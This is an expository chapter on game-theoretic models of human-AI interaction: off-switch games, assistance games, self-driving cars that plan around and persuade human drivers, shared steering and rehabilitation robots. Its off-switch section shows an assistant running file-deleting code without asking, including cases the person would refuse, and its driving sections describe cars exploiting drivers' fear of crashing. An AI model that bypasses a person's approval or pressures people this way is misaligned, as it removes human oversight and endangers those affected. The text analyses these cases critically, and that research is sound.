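In the off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player information the other lacks. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

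| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she says no, and 2 on version 2.0, so she says yes. The pair earns an average of 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking the person and to ask her only about modern code. Legacy code earns 1 on average. When the assistant asks, she knows the code is modern and says yes only to version 2.0, so modern code earns 2.5 on average and the pair earns 1.75 overall. Although the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goal, it still bypasses her half the time, including cases where the result is −1 and she would have refused had she known everything.

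Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. Between these extremes, they show that the robot may defer less as the person learns more.

Their table can illustrate this. Suppose she doesn't know which version she has. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average and modern code 0, so she may as well approve everything, and an assistant that always asks does as well as possible. Once she finds out her version, the best plan requires the assistant to stop asking about legacy code, so it consults her less often, and the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 1.75. The earlier deference had little value in this case because she approved whatever the assistant proposed.

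The same pattern appears when the robot has less information or the players can exchange limited messages. Giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff, but the robot may defer less. If either the person or the robot could describe their whole observation to the other, the listener could safely decide alone, which would raise the payoff in the example to 2. These results assume a single decision, a rational person and no penalty for asking.

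### Playing the game many times

A person and her assistant usually have many chances to learn how to work together. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a game repeated over $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees her current goal $\theta_t$ and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Her goal may change from round to round, but not in reaction to what either of them did. The assistant observes the reward after each round, unlike the robot in the original model.

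They measure success by assistance regret, which compares the pair with the best fixed pair of policies they could have chosen in hindsight:

$$\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The policy $\pi_H$ specifies how the person acts for each goal, $\pi_A$ specifies how the assistant responds to each of her actions, and $r_t$ is the reward they get. The factor $\alpha$ is the share of the best possible total reward that they have to match.

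If a person has ten possible goals, and she and the assistant have five actions each, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the person's actions like buttons. The assistant's policy determines what each button does, and she presses the one that best suits her current goal. It is then enough to choose good functions for the buttons. Each new function adds less when the others already serve most of her goals, a property mathematicians call submodularity. Fast methods for such problems guarantee at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best total value.

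They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 63% with the regret per round shrinking to zero, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists believe they are not. This limit applies to the hardest cases, so a real pair may do much better. It also holds when a single planner controls both players, so the difficulty lies in finding a good code and not only in agreeing on one.

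### Why one player should be stable

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the two players different tasks so that they can play well together without a central planner. The person works out a plan for both players, follows her half, and rarely changes the plan. For each of her actions, the assistant keeps a separate record of which responses have recently earned the most, and it adapts when the results change.

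The assistant has to relearn its responses each time the person changes her plan. If she changes it about $\sqrt{T}$ times over $T$ rounds, relearning adds about $\sqrt{T\cdot\sqrt{T}} = T^{3/4}$ regret. The average regret per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the pair agree beforehand on a codebook in which sequences of her actions stand for assistant policies, she can spell out each new plan instead of leaving the assistant to discover it. Total regret then falls to about $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds.

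If both players adapt quickly, each learns to respond to behavior that is about to change. A person whose behavior is stable gives the assistant something fixed to respond to, much as a leader's commitment does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier research in which players converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium when one learns more stably than the other.

The result requires a lot of the person, who has to run the planning algorithm, while the assistant needs to know only its own options and the rewards. People have stable habits, but they don't choose them by online submodular optimisation. The assistant may also not observe the reward, since people don't rate everything it does for them.

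### What each order of moves costs

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues remark that in a common-interest game the best equilibrium is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium. In the paperclip game, the person could commit to making one of each item when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, and otherwise two of the item she prefers. The robot's best response is to make 50 of each when she makes one of each, and otherwise 90 of whatever she made. If the robot committed to this rule first, her best response would be that same policy, so the pair of policies is the same whoever commits first.

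The remark is about policies, but it does matter who acts first, because a robot that acts before the person can't use what her action reveals. The following values for the paperclip game are averages over all possible goals.

| Order of moves | Average value |
|---|---|
| The robot acts first and makes 50 of each | 51.5 |
| The robot proposes 90 paperclips and makes 50 of each if she refuses | 60.4 |
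| The person acts first, considering only her own items | 69.0 |
| The person acts first and anticipates the robot's response | 69.27 |
| The robot knows $\theta$ | 69.28 |

Most of the benefit comes from letting the person act first, and deliberate teaching adds only 0.27 on average. By asking a single yes-or-no question, the robot can recover about half of what it loses by going first. If the robot offered the person all three of its options, she would choose the best one and they would reach 69.28, provided that asking carried no penalty and she understood the options.

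The robot loses less by going first if the person's goal stays the same from round to round. After the robot has made 50 of each, the person's own two items show which kind she prefers. In the next round the robot can make 90 of that kind before she acts, for an average value of 69, so it loses 17.5 only in the first round. If her goal changes at random every round, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' model allows, the robot loses about that much each time.

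Acting first also makes the person's slips more harmful. If she accidentally makes two staples when $\theta$ is 0.9, the robot makes 90 more and the total value is 9.2 instead of 82.8. Had the robot gone first, the same slip would have lowered the total by 1.6. Even so, a robot that knows how often she slips should follow her lead unless she makes the wrong kind more than about 39% of the time.

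## Cars that plan around a human driver's response

When a self-driving car tries to merge in front of a human driver, both benefit from avoiding a crash, but each does better if the other gives way. Commitment can therefore help the car, as it helped von Stackelberg's leading firm.

Most planners for autonomous cars ignore how other drivers might respond to the car. They predict where other vehicles will go, treat the predictions as fixed, and look for a path that avoids those vehicles. Suppose a car needs a 30-metre gap to merge, and the vehicles in the next lane are 25 metres apart. One of the drivers might drop back 5 metres if the car began to move over, but the planner predicts no large enough gap, so the car waits. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes the result as cars that never get to merge on a highway, or get stuck at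 four-way stops.

### Planning through the driver's best response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the car the leader. It considers a short sequence of steering and acceleration commands, $u_R$, and works out the driver's best response, $u_H^*$. It then chooses the plan that gives it the highest reward once she has responded. If $x_0$ is the current state of the road, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are the total rewards of the car and the driver over the plan, the problem is

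$$\max_{u_R}\ R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H).$$

The car carries out the first step of its plan and then solves the problem again.

In the full game, the driver would also try to influence the car. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) leaves this out because the full game takes too long to solve, it can have many equilibria with no way to tell which one applies, and people don't solve games in everyday tasks.

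To improve a plan, the car has to know how a small change would affect its reward, both directly and through the driver:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}.$$

The last factor is the difficult one, because the driver's response comes out of an optimisation and has no formula of its own. But at her optimum, the derivative of her reward with respect to her own actions is zero, and it has to stay zero when the car's plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives

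$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}.$$

For example, suppose the car noses $x$ metres into the driver's lane and she chooses her speed $v$. She would like to drive at 30 metres per second, but the speed at which she feels safe falls by 8 metres per second for every metre the car moves in. Her reward is $-(v-30)^2-(v-30+8x)^2$. The two second derivatives are −4 and −16, so the formula gives −4, which means she slows down by 4 metres per second for each metre the car moves in. The car can calculate this without solving her problem again for every small change to its plan.

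This only finds a plan that is better than similar plans, and it requires the driver's response to change smoothly. In the experiments in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), planning with a best-response model also took roughly four times as long as planning with a naive model whose prediction stayed fixed.

The car also needs the driver's reward function. Sadigh writes it as a weighted sum of features: distance from the edges of the road, position in the lane, speed, heading, and distance from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights that make the driver's recorded driving most probable, on the assumption that the probability of choosing a manoeuvre rises exponentially with its reward. The recordings came from one person driving among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers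 and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview, also describes learning the weights from people's preferences.

### How drivers reacted

Some of the car's behaviour looked like signalling, although nobody had programmed it with any signals. It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. The designers produced these effects by adding a term for the driver's speed or position to the car's reward. But the car also merged in front of people simply because this got it to its destination faster. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate that, in the same situation, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her.

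Sadigh compared a car rewarded for speed and safety with one also rewarded for affecting the human driver. Ten people with at least two years' driving experience tried three scenarios in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

| Intended effect | What the drivers did | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drove more slowly | $F(1,160)=228.54$ |
| Move left or right | Moved in the intended direction | $F(2,227)=55.58$ |
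| Go first at an intersection | Went first more often | $\chi^2(1,129)=106.41$ |

All three results were significant at $p<0.0001$. The drivers moved in the intended direction, though they did not match a simulated driver who followed the car's model exactly.

These large test statistics come from repeated drives by only ten people, in a simulator where nobody could be hurt in a crash. They are good evidence that a car can push drivers in a chosen direction, but weaker evidence on whether leading drivers is better than avoiding them. Dragan describes the baseline as a car that treats the person as an obstacle, but in Sadigh's account the two cars differed in what they were rewarded for.

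### A plan the driver cannot see

The model assumes that the driver responds to the car's plan for the next few moments, but she can see only what the car is doing now. Sadigh argues that the plan is short enough for the driver to extrapolate. This is plausible for a car already halfway across the lane line, but less so for one that hasn't begun to move over.

The following merge has two steps. First, the car either holds its lane or edges over the line, and it loses 1 point if it edges over. The driver then either keeps her speed or eases off. If she eases off, she loses 1 point and a gap opens. If she keeps her speed after the car has edged over, she loses 3 points for the near miss. In the second step, the car either drops in behind her, which gains it 6 points, or cuts in front. Cutting in front gains it 10 points if there is a gap and 4 if there isn't, but without a gap she has to brake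 hard and loses 5 points.

A car that plans as an open-loop leader decides to hold its lane and then cut in. It assumes that the driver knows this plan and will ease off immediately, since losing 1 is better than losing 5, so it predicts a payoff of 10 for itself. But the driver sees only a car holding its lane, and she keeps her speed. No gap opens, so the car has to cut in without one or merge behind her.

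A car that acts as a feedback leader works backwards from the second step. If there is no gap at that step, it will drop in behind the driver, so she loses nothing by keeping her speed when she sees it hold its lane. If she sees it edge over, she prefers easing off to a near miss. The car therefore edges over, she eases off, and it cuts in.

| Leader | First action | Car expects | Car gets | Driver gets |
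|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, keeps to its plan | Holds its lane | 10 | 4 | −5 |
| Open-loop, then recalculates | Holds its lane | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Feedback | Edges over | 9 | 9 | −1 |

A turn signal would not fix the open-loop plan, because the driver could still figure out that the car will merge behind her if she leaves no gap. The feedback leader succeeds by doing something she can see and has an immediate reason to respond to.

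### Feedback play on two levels

In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues object that the earlier planner makes the human a "pure follower", who accommodates the car's whole plan and never tries to influence it. In their feedback version, the driver's response is partly random. If $Q_H$ is the value of a response to her, counting what happens afterwards, its probability given the state of the road $s$ and the car's current action $a_A$ is

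$$P(a_H\mid s,a_A)\ \propto\ e^{\,\beta Q_H(s,a_A,a_H)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ represents the car's confidence in its model of the driver. In that model, she responds at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always gives her best response when $\beta$ is very high.

Like the helper-AI algorithm, the car solves this game backwards from the last step. The difference is that it turns the driver's values into probabilities and chooses the action that is best on average over her possible responses:

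$$V_A^k(s)=\max_{a_A}\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid s,a_A)\big[r_A(s,a_A,a_H)+V_A^{k+1}(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. The driver's own values assume that the car will act in the same way later, so she looks ahead too, but she doesn't rely on a plan that the car may drop.

In the merging example with $\beta=1$, the driver eases off 88% of the time after the car edges over. Edging over is then worth 8.5 to the car, and holding its lane 7.1. With $\beta=0.3$ she eases off only 65% of the time, and holding its lane becomes slightly better (7.7 against 7.6), partly because she might ease off by chance even if the car holds its lane.

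The full calculation would be too large for a real car. Describing both vehicles takes eight numbers, and a grid with 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion points. Fisac and colleagues therefore split the problem into two levels:

- The strategic planner looks five seconds ahead in half-second steps, using a simplified model of how vehicles move. In one version it tracks only the distance between the vehicles, their relative speed and the car's position across the road, which takes 73,831 grid points. Another version also allows the driver to change lanes.
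- The tactical planner looks half a second ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, with realistic vehicle motion. It adds the strategic value of the position in which its short plan would leave the car.

The car only has to look up the strategic values, which were computed in advance. Its tactical planner omits the gradient term for the car's influence on the driver. The planner predicts the driver's path, improves the car's path, and repeats. The car leads in the strategic game, but at each step of the tactical game it takes the driver's path as given.

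They compared the two-level planner with the tactical planner alone on a simulated two-lane highway.

| Manoeuvre | Tactical planner alone | Two-level planner |
|---|---|---|
| Merge from ahead of the driver | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Merge from behind the driver | Overtakes but stays in the right lane | Overtakes and merges |
| Overtake from behind in the same lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Version that keeps the driver in her lane: changes lanes, overtakes and returns |

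To test whether the two-level planner did better simply because it looks further ahead, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started its search from several different manoeuvres. It still failed to overtake. When the simulated driver held a steady 24 metres per second, the car repeatedly predicted that she would speed up out of its way and had to brake abruptly.

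Replanning can often make up for a poor model of a partner. In an online study with 234 people that Dragan describes, a robot that recalculated a shared route after each of the person's moves finished faster than one that kept its original plan. Replanning didn't help in the driving comparison because every new plan repeated the same mistake about what the driver knew. The comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of foresight and information, since the extended planner looked two seconds ahead and the strategic planner looked five. All the drivers in it were simulated.

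A car can also drive aggressively under feedback play. With the version that allowed the driver to change lanes, the car first closed in on her from behind to get her to move over, and would overtake in the other lane only if she didn't. Fisac and colleagues had rewarded it for being in front, and they point out that how aggressively a car drives depends on the reward its designers choose.

### When either driver might lead

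So far the car has always been the leader, but at an intersection without signals it may not be clear who will go first. In 2020, Nan Li and colleagues proposed a model in which each driver has a role that the other must infer. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) builds on that model.

The roles in this model are closer to intentions than to an order of moves. A "follower" intends to yield, and chooses the path with the best worst-case outcome across the other vehicle's possible actions. A "leader" assumes that the other driver will behave this cautiously, and goes ahead. Both vehicles may be leaders at once, or both followers. Each vehicle infers the other's role by predicting where a leader and a follower would have moved, and comparing those predictions with the other vehicle's actual position.

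He and colleagues allow the driver to change roles. With some probability $p_a$, she becomes a follower if she comes to think the car is a leader, and a leader if she comes to think it is a follower. The car uses this to persuade her. It considers 11 speed profiles over the next five seconds and predicts how each would look to her partway through. It then chooses the profile with the best average result, while trying to keep the chance of coming within 7.5 metres of her below 2%.

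Both vehicles start about 20 metres from the simulated intersection, moving at about 4 metres per second. Each row below shows how often the car arrived first in 1,000 runs for each starting role.

| Car's planner | Driver's true $p_a$ | Car's estimate of $p_a$ | Driver starts as leader | Driver starts as follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role model only | 1 | none | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Persuasive | 1 | 1 | 87.8% | 96.4% |
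| Persuasive | 0.3 | 1 | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| Persuasive | 1 | 0.98 | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Persuasive | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0% | 38.9% |

Without persuasion, the starting roles largely decide who goes first. When a driver means to go first, a persuasive car usually gets her to yield. It often succeeds even when she is much less willing to switch than it estimates, probably because she reconsiders repeatedly. If drivers had a 30% chance of switching each time they reconsidered, 83% would have switched after five occasions.

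He and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp drop between estimates of 0.98 and 0.95 comes from the 2% safety limit. If the car estimates that 5% of drivers won't give way, it treats pushing ahead as too risky and yields. So whether it persuades anyone depends on a difference of a few percentage points in a number it can't observe directly. The limit also relies on that estimate being accurate. If the car treats the driver as certain to switch when $p_a$ is really 0.3, it underestimates the risk. None of the runs ended in a collision, but the simulated drivers followed the same model of roles that the car used to predict them. He and colleagues leave for future work both tests with people and comparisons with planners that don't persuade.

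### Exploiting the driver's caution

All these cars achieve their goals partly because the driver wants to avoid a crash. A leader that treats her caution as certain can exploit it. Suppose the merging car has a third option, cutting in immediately. If the driver brakes hard, the car gains 9.5 and she loses 5. If she doesn't, they crash and each loses 100. Braking is her best response, so the car predicts a reward of 9.5 and cuts in rather than edging over, which is worth 9. Its reward doesn't include her loss of 5, and the more she fears a crash, the more confidently it predicts that she will brake.

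The human driver may be distracted. If a distracted driver reacts to neither manoeuvre, and a car that has only edged over can still drop back behind her in time, cutting in immediately becomes the worse option once about one driver in 210 is distracted. Random responses of the kind that Fisac and colleagues use don't capture this, because they make mistakes rarer as the stakes rise, while a distracted driver is just as likely to miss the car when the stakes are high. With such responses and $\beta=1$, the chance that the driver fails to brake would be about $e^{-95}$.

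The evidence that influence can make a car dangerous comes from simulation. When Fisac and colleagues put the gradient term for the driver's response back into the tactical planner, the car tried to merge from behind before it had overtaken the driver, and they collided. In other situations the term made no difference. They recommend leaving it out, which also saves computing time. They also found that lowering $\beta$, the car's confidence in its model of the driver, made the car more careful. With $\beta$ below 0.3, it stayed behind her. This reduces the risk, but a car with too little confidence goes back to waiting for a gap.

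The car can instead learn what kind of driver it faces. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car starts with several possible reward functions for the driver and updates the probability of each as she reacts. It also receives a reward for reducing its uncertainty, so it inches into an intersection or nudges towards her lane to see what she does. This identified drivers' styles and attentiveness significantly better than passive observation, and studies with people supported the method. But each probe also puts slight pressure on the driver to react, and a distracted driver is least able to do so safely.

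A more direct remedy is to include the driver's interests in the car's reward. In the merging example, edging over earns the car a higher reward than cutting in immediately once her payoff has more than one eighth of the weight of its own. Bansal (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested this idea with 21 people and six levels of selfishness, in a simulation where the car and the driver had to merge into each other's lanes. Both merged faster when the car balanced the two rewards. The car lost nothing by considering the driver in that task, because each needed the other to make room. When only the car needs to change lanes, as in the example, it may have to accept a lower payoff of its own. How drivers behave after many encounters with a car that pushes them is a separate experimental question.

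## Shared steering and physical assistance: who leads

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same device at the same time, so its movement depends on both of them. The merging car and the driver behind it, by contrast, controlled separate vehicles. Examples of shared control include lane-keeping systems and robot arms that help someone carry a heavy part or exercise a weak limb.

*Modelling Human-Automation Interactions in a Haptic Shared Control Framework* (Yeravdekar, 2020) describes two ways to share the steering of a car. With input mixing, a computer takes a weighted average of the driver's command and its own. If the computer sets the weights and gets them wrong, the driver can't regain control. With haptic shared control, the driver and a motor turn the same wheel, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and can overrule it.

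### A steering game

Let $x_t$ be the car's distance to the left of its lane's centre. Let $u_D$ and $u_A$ be the steering of the driver and the automation, measured by how far each would move the car in one step. Then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_{D,t} + u_{A,t}.$$

Each side has a target path $r_i$ and a cost that rises with the squared distance from that path and with its own squared effort:

$$J_i = \sum_t \big[\,q_i\,(x_{t+1}-r_{i,t+1})^2 + u_{i,t}^2\,\big], \qquad i = D, A.$$

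This is a linear-quadratic game, because the motion is linear and the costs are quadratic. Realistic versions add the car's heading and the mechanics of the driver's arms, but each side's best response is still a linear function of what the other does.

Suppose the car starts at 0, there is only one step, and both weights $q_i$ are 1. The driver wants to stay at 0, but the automation has detected something in the lane and aims for 3 metres to the left. The best responses are $u_D = -u_A/2$ and $u_A = (3-u_D)/2$, so the driver cancels half of the automation's input.

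| Arrangement | Driver steers | Automation steers | Car ends at | Driver's cost | Automation's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash play | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Driver leads | −0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.48 |
| Automation leads | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Joint plan with the lowest total cost | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

When the automation leads, it steers less because it expects the driver to cancel half of its steering, so the car ends up closer to the driver's target than under Nash play. When the driver leads, she steers less for the same reason, and the car ends up closer to the automation's target. Leading lowers the leader's cost compared with Nash play, but it lowers the follower's cost by more, so each side would prefer the other to lead. Von Stackelberg's leading firm preferred to lead because its rival produced less when it produced more, whereas the follower here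 steers against the leader.

As leader, the automation also has to keep steering 1.2, even though 1.8 would be its best choice once the driver has settled on −0.6. A motor can change its force many times a second, and if both sides keep adjusting to each other, they end up at the Nash solution. Nash play is therefore the more natural description of two parties holding one wheel, unless something stops one of them from adjusting.

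The limited evidence from real drivers is compatible with this. Na and Cole developed a game-theoretic model of a driver sharing the steering with a collision-avoidance controller. Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2023), in *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, summarise a steering experiment with six people in which a non-cooperative game described their behaviour better than standard optimal control. By "non-cooperative" they mean Nash play, and they treat leader-follower games separately. They also note that in such studies experimenters had programmed the machines to behave non-cooperatively. The result supports the view that drivers respond to the automation, but it doesn't show whether they would follow if the automation led.

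Yeravdekar compared Nash and Stackelberg play in simulations of a driver and an automation system with different target paths, varying how firmly each held the wheel. (He calls the Nash case "leader-leader", although neither side commits before the other.) At the same firmness, the Stackelberg solution gave "possibly better" path-following. It matters whose path is meant, because in the steering example the car's distance from the driver's path falls from 1 to 0.6 if the automation leads but rises to 1.2 if the driver leads.

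### An assistant that adopts the driver's goals

Zhao and Zhu (2024), in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning Based Shared Control for Assistive Driving*, avoid the conflict by having the assistance system estimate and maximise the driver's utility function rather than pursue a goal of its own. The system leads by announcing a policy for the next five steps, and the driver responds to it. In the system's plans, the driver acts only at the first and fourth steps, because people can't plan as quickly as a computer. The solution is a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium.

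As in the traffic models, the driver's response is partly random. If the system takes action $a$ with probability $y(a)$, she chooses action $b$ with probability

$$P(b) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_a y(a)\,g(a,b)\Big),$$

where $g(a,b)$ is the value of the two actions to her, including what follows. A higher $\lambda$ means that she picks the better action more reliably. Zhao and Zhu set it at 10.

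The system can observe the driver's actions but not her utility, and learning each new driver's utility from scratch would take too long. Zhao and Zhu therefore use meta-learning, which trains on several types of driver to find a starting model that adapts quickly to any of them. Let $L_\theta(g)$ measure how badly a model $g$ predicts drivers of type $\theta$. Training looks for the model that solves

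$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[L_\theta\big(g - \eta\,\nabla L_\theta(g)\big)\Big].$$

The term in the inner brackets is the model after one small correction (of size $\eta$) on that type's data. The training objective therefore measures how well a starting model predicts after the correction. When a new driver starts driving, the system makes 20 such corrections, each based on ten recorded drives.

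The case study uses a grid with three lanes, ten positions along the road and three speeds. The car has to get past obstacles and stop at the end of one lane. Five types of simulated driver weigh distance, obstacles and turning differently.

- With a model adapted to the driver, the car reached the destination for all five types.
- A careful driver without assistance got stuck in her lane.
- With the average model, before adaptation, the car also failed to arrive.
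- When an aggressive driver braked near an obstacle and later turned by mistake, the car arrived one step late. It was also one step late when a careful driver braked unexpectedly.

These are individual runs, and the simulated drivers choose exactly as the system assumes. The unassisted driver also seems to have still planned as if she could act in only two of the next five steps, which would have put her at a disadvantage.

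Copying the driver's utility has a further problem. Her choices at a given moment show how she ranks her own options, but they don't show whether she likes what the system is doing. Suppose she dislikes its braking by the same amount whatever she does herself. That amount cancels out of the formula for $P(b)$, so her choice at that moment contains no information about it. But the system needs to know it when deciding whether to brake. (Her earlier choices may help, if she avoids situations in which the system is likely to brake.)

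The system also adopts driver preferences that other people might question. In the simulation, it helped an aggressive driver pass between obstacles in two lanes, whereas the other driver types steered away.

### What a guide has to know about its follower

The driving system grew out of research on robots that guide less capable robots. In *Stackelberg Strategic Guidance for Heterogeneous Robots Collaboration* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2022), two simulated arms sort objects into their proper places. The leading arm plans two rounds ahead, while the follower considers only the current round. The leader knows exactly how the follower makes decisions and can adopt the follower's utility as its own.

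The pair completed all ten test cases. Two arms that each made the best immediate move completed only six, and in the other four they got stuck repeating the same moves. But those arms lacked foresight as well as a leader, so the comparison doesn't show how much leading contributed. Zhao and colleagues also made the follower act at random in some rounds, or ignore the leader's advice and take the best immediate move. The leader then recalculated its plan, and the pair still finished the task, but with a lower total utility.

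A guide rarely has a complete model of its follower. Zhao and Zhu (2022), in *Stackelberg Meta-Learning for Strategic Guidance in Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning*, had the leader learn one. A simulated drone guided ground vehicles past four obstacles. The drone used 75,000 samples to learn an average model of how five types of vehicle respond, then used 1,000 more to adapt the model to a particular vehicle in about five seconds. All five types reached the destination with guidance, and none did without it.

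These vehicles were easy to lead, however, because their cost functions weighted closeness to the drone five to ten times as heavily as closeness to the destination. A driver has no such built-in reason to follow her car's suggestions.

A leader that plans with a wrong model of its follower can leave the follower behind. In *Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Trajectory Guidance for Multi-Robot Systems with Koopman Operator* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023), the leader learns how the follower moves without inferring its goal. The Koopman method represents complicated motion as linear motion in a larger set of variables, which roughly halved planning time compared with using the exact model. The leader guided the follower successfully from all three starting points tested.

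Two other learned models did worse. A neural network failed from one starting point and a simpler linear model from two. In the linear model's failures, the leader had already passed an obstacle and wrongly predicted that the follower would get round it too. On one test trajectory, the network predicted the first three steps better than the Koopman model, but its errors then grew, which is a problem for a guide that plans several steps ahead.

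In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) studied leaders whose beliefs about the follower are updated partway through a game. They prove that a leader with mistaken beliefs can end up with a lower total cost than one that knew the truth throughout. In open-loop play, the opening moves are best only as part of the full plan. A leader that later replans abandons the rest of that plan, and a mistaken belief may happen to produce opening moves that better suit what the leader actually does. They show that feedback play doesn't rule out this result either.

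A low cost is therefore poor evidence that a leader's model of its follower is accurate. Guides that replan at every step, such as the drone, need a separate check on their predictions. Accurate models are still preferable, because a leader can't predict which mistakes will help.

Designers usually let the more capable robot lead. *Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Learning for Collaborative Assembly Task Planning* (Zhao, Shi and Zhu, 2024) recommends this for pairs of assembly robots. Its learning method completed eight simulated tasks faster than three alternatives. The paper also cites a study of screw removal in which the human operator leads and the robot chooses a safe and efficient way to help. When a person is involved, designers may have reasons besides computing power for choosing the leader.

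### Shifting the lead between person and robot

When a person and a robot arm move the same object, each may have information the other lacks. The person may see an obstacle that the robot hasn't detected, while the robot's sensors may show that the arm is about to reach its limit.

Li and colleagues' 2019 controller treats the person and the robot as equals. It estimates how the person is controlling the movement and computes the robot's side of a Nash equilibrium. A designer can produce different kinds of behaviour by changing the controller's parameters, but neither party commits before the other.

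Franceschi and colleagues instead switch between two ways of sharing control, a method they call role arbitration. They chose not to use Stackelberg games because one player would always have to anticipate the other, which they considered hard to implement. They found it easier to switch roles between players who act as equals.

Their controller calculates a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 from four measurements: how freely the arm can still move, and its distances from the nearest object, the edge of its workspace and the target. It uses fuzzy logic, which combines rules about conditions that can be partly true, such as "the object is near". The value falls when the arm approaches a danger or gets close to the target, where precision matters.

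- If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the robot computes a joint plan that minimises $\alpha J_H + (1-\alpha)J_R$, where $J_H$ and $J_R$ are the person's and the robot's costs. Franceschi and colleagues describe the person as leading.
- If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, each side minimises its own cost as in Nash play, and the robot pulls the arm back towards its planned path. They describe the robot as leading.

"Leading" here means having more influence over the movement, and neither party commits first. In the steering example, a joint plan with $\alpha = 0.8$ would lower the driver's cost to 0.28 and the automation's to 6.34, both lower than in any of the Nash or leader-follower arrangements. But the plan requires the driver to steer slightly towards the automation's target, and nothing binds her to do so. Similarly, the robot in Franceschi and colleagues' controller computes both halves of the plan but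 carries out only its own.

The robot also has to estimate where the person wants to go. It shifts its estimate of her target in the direction she pushes.

Franceschi and colleagues tested the controller with five people, who used a handle to move a robot arm to a target and back. They compared the controller with manual guidance, in which the arm simply yields to the person, and impedance control, in which a simulated spring pulls the arm towards a planned path.

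| Task | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Role arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a virtual obstacle known only to the robot | Collides | Almost always avoids it | Almost always avoids it |
| Avoid an obstacle known only to the person | Avoids it, but two people overextended the arm and triggered an emergency stop | Avoids it, but sometimes leaves the safe workspace | Avoids it and stays within the workspace best |
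| Visit an extra point known only to the person | Reaches it | Can't reach it | Reaches it |

Role arbitration was the only method that did well in all three tasks. Impedance control generally required the most force from the person. At the final target, role arbitration was about as accurate as impedance control and more accurate than manual guidance.

The experiment was small. The participants knew the robot might take control, and the experimenters had asked them to let it lead if they felt this happening. The results therefore show that people can feel the robot taking over and cooperate when asked, but not that they would do so unprompted.

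It is also unclear how much the game theory contributed. Franceschi and colleagues say their controller behaves like manual guidance with added assistance when there is no danger, and more like impedance control when there is. A simple controller that switched between those two might have done nearly as well, but they didn't test one. They also say $\alpha$ affects the outcome much more than the person's cost function does, so the switching rule is a likely source of much of the benefit.

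### When the patient lets the robot do the work

In rehabilitation, a robot can help too much even when it and the patient agree on the movement. Suppose a patient is trying to move her arm 3 units, and her cost is her squared shortfall plus her squared effort. If the robot contributes $u_R$, her best response is an effort of $(3-u_R)/2$, so each unit of help reduces her effort by half a unit. Rehabilitation researchers call this slacking. It minimizes her cost but defeats the purpose of the exercise.

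The following figures come from this invented example.

| What the robot does | Robot's contribution | Patient's effort | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Nash play, with no cost for its own effort | 3 | 0 | 3 |
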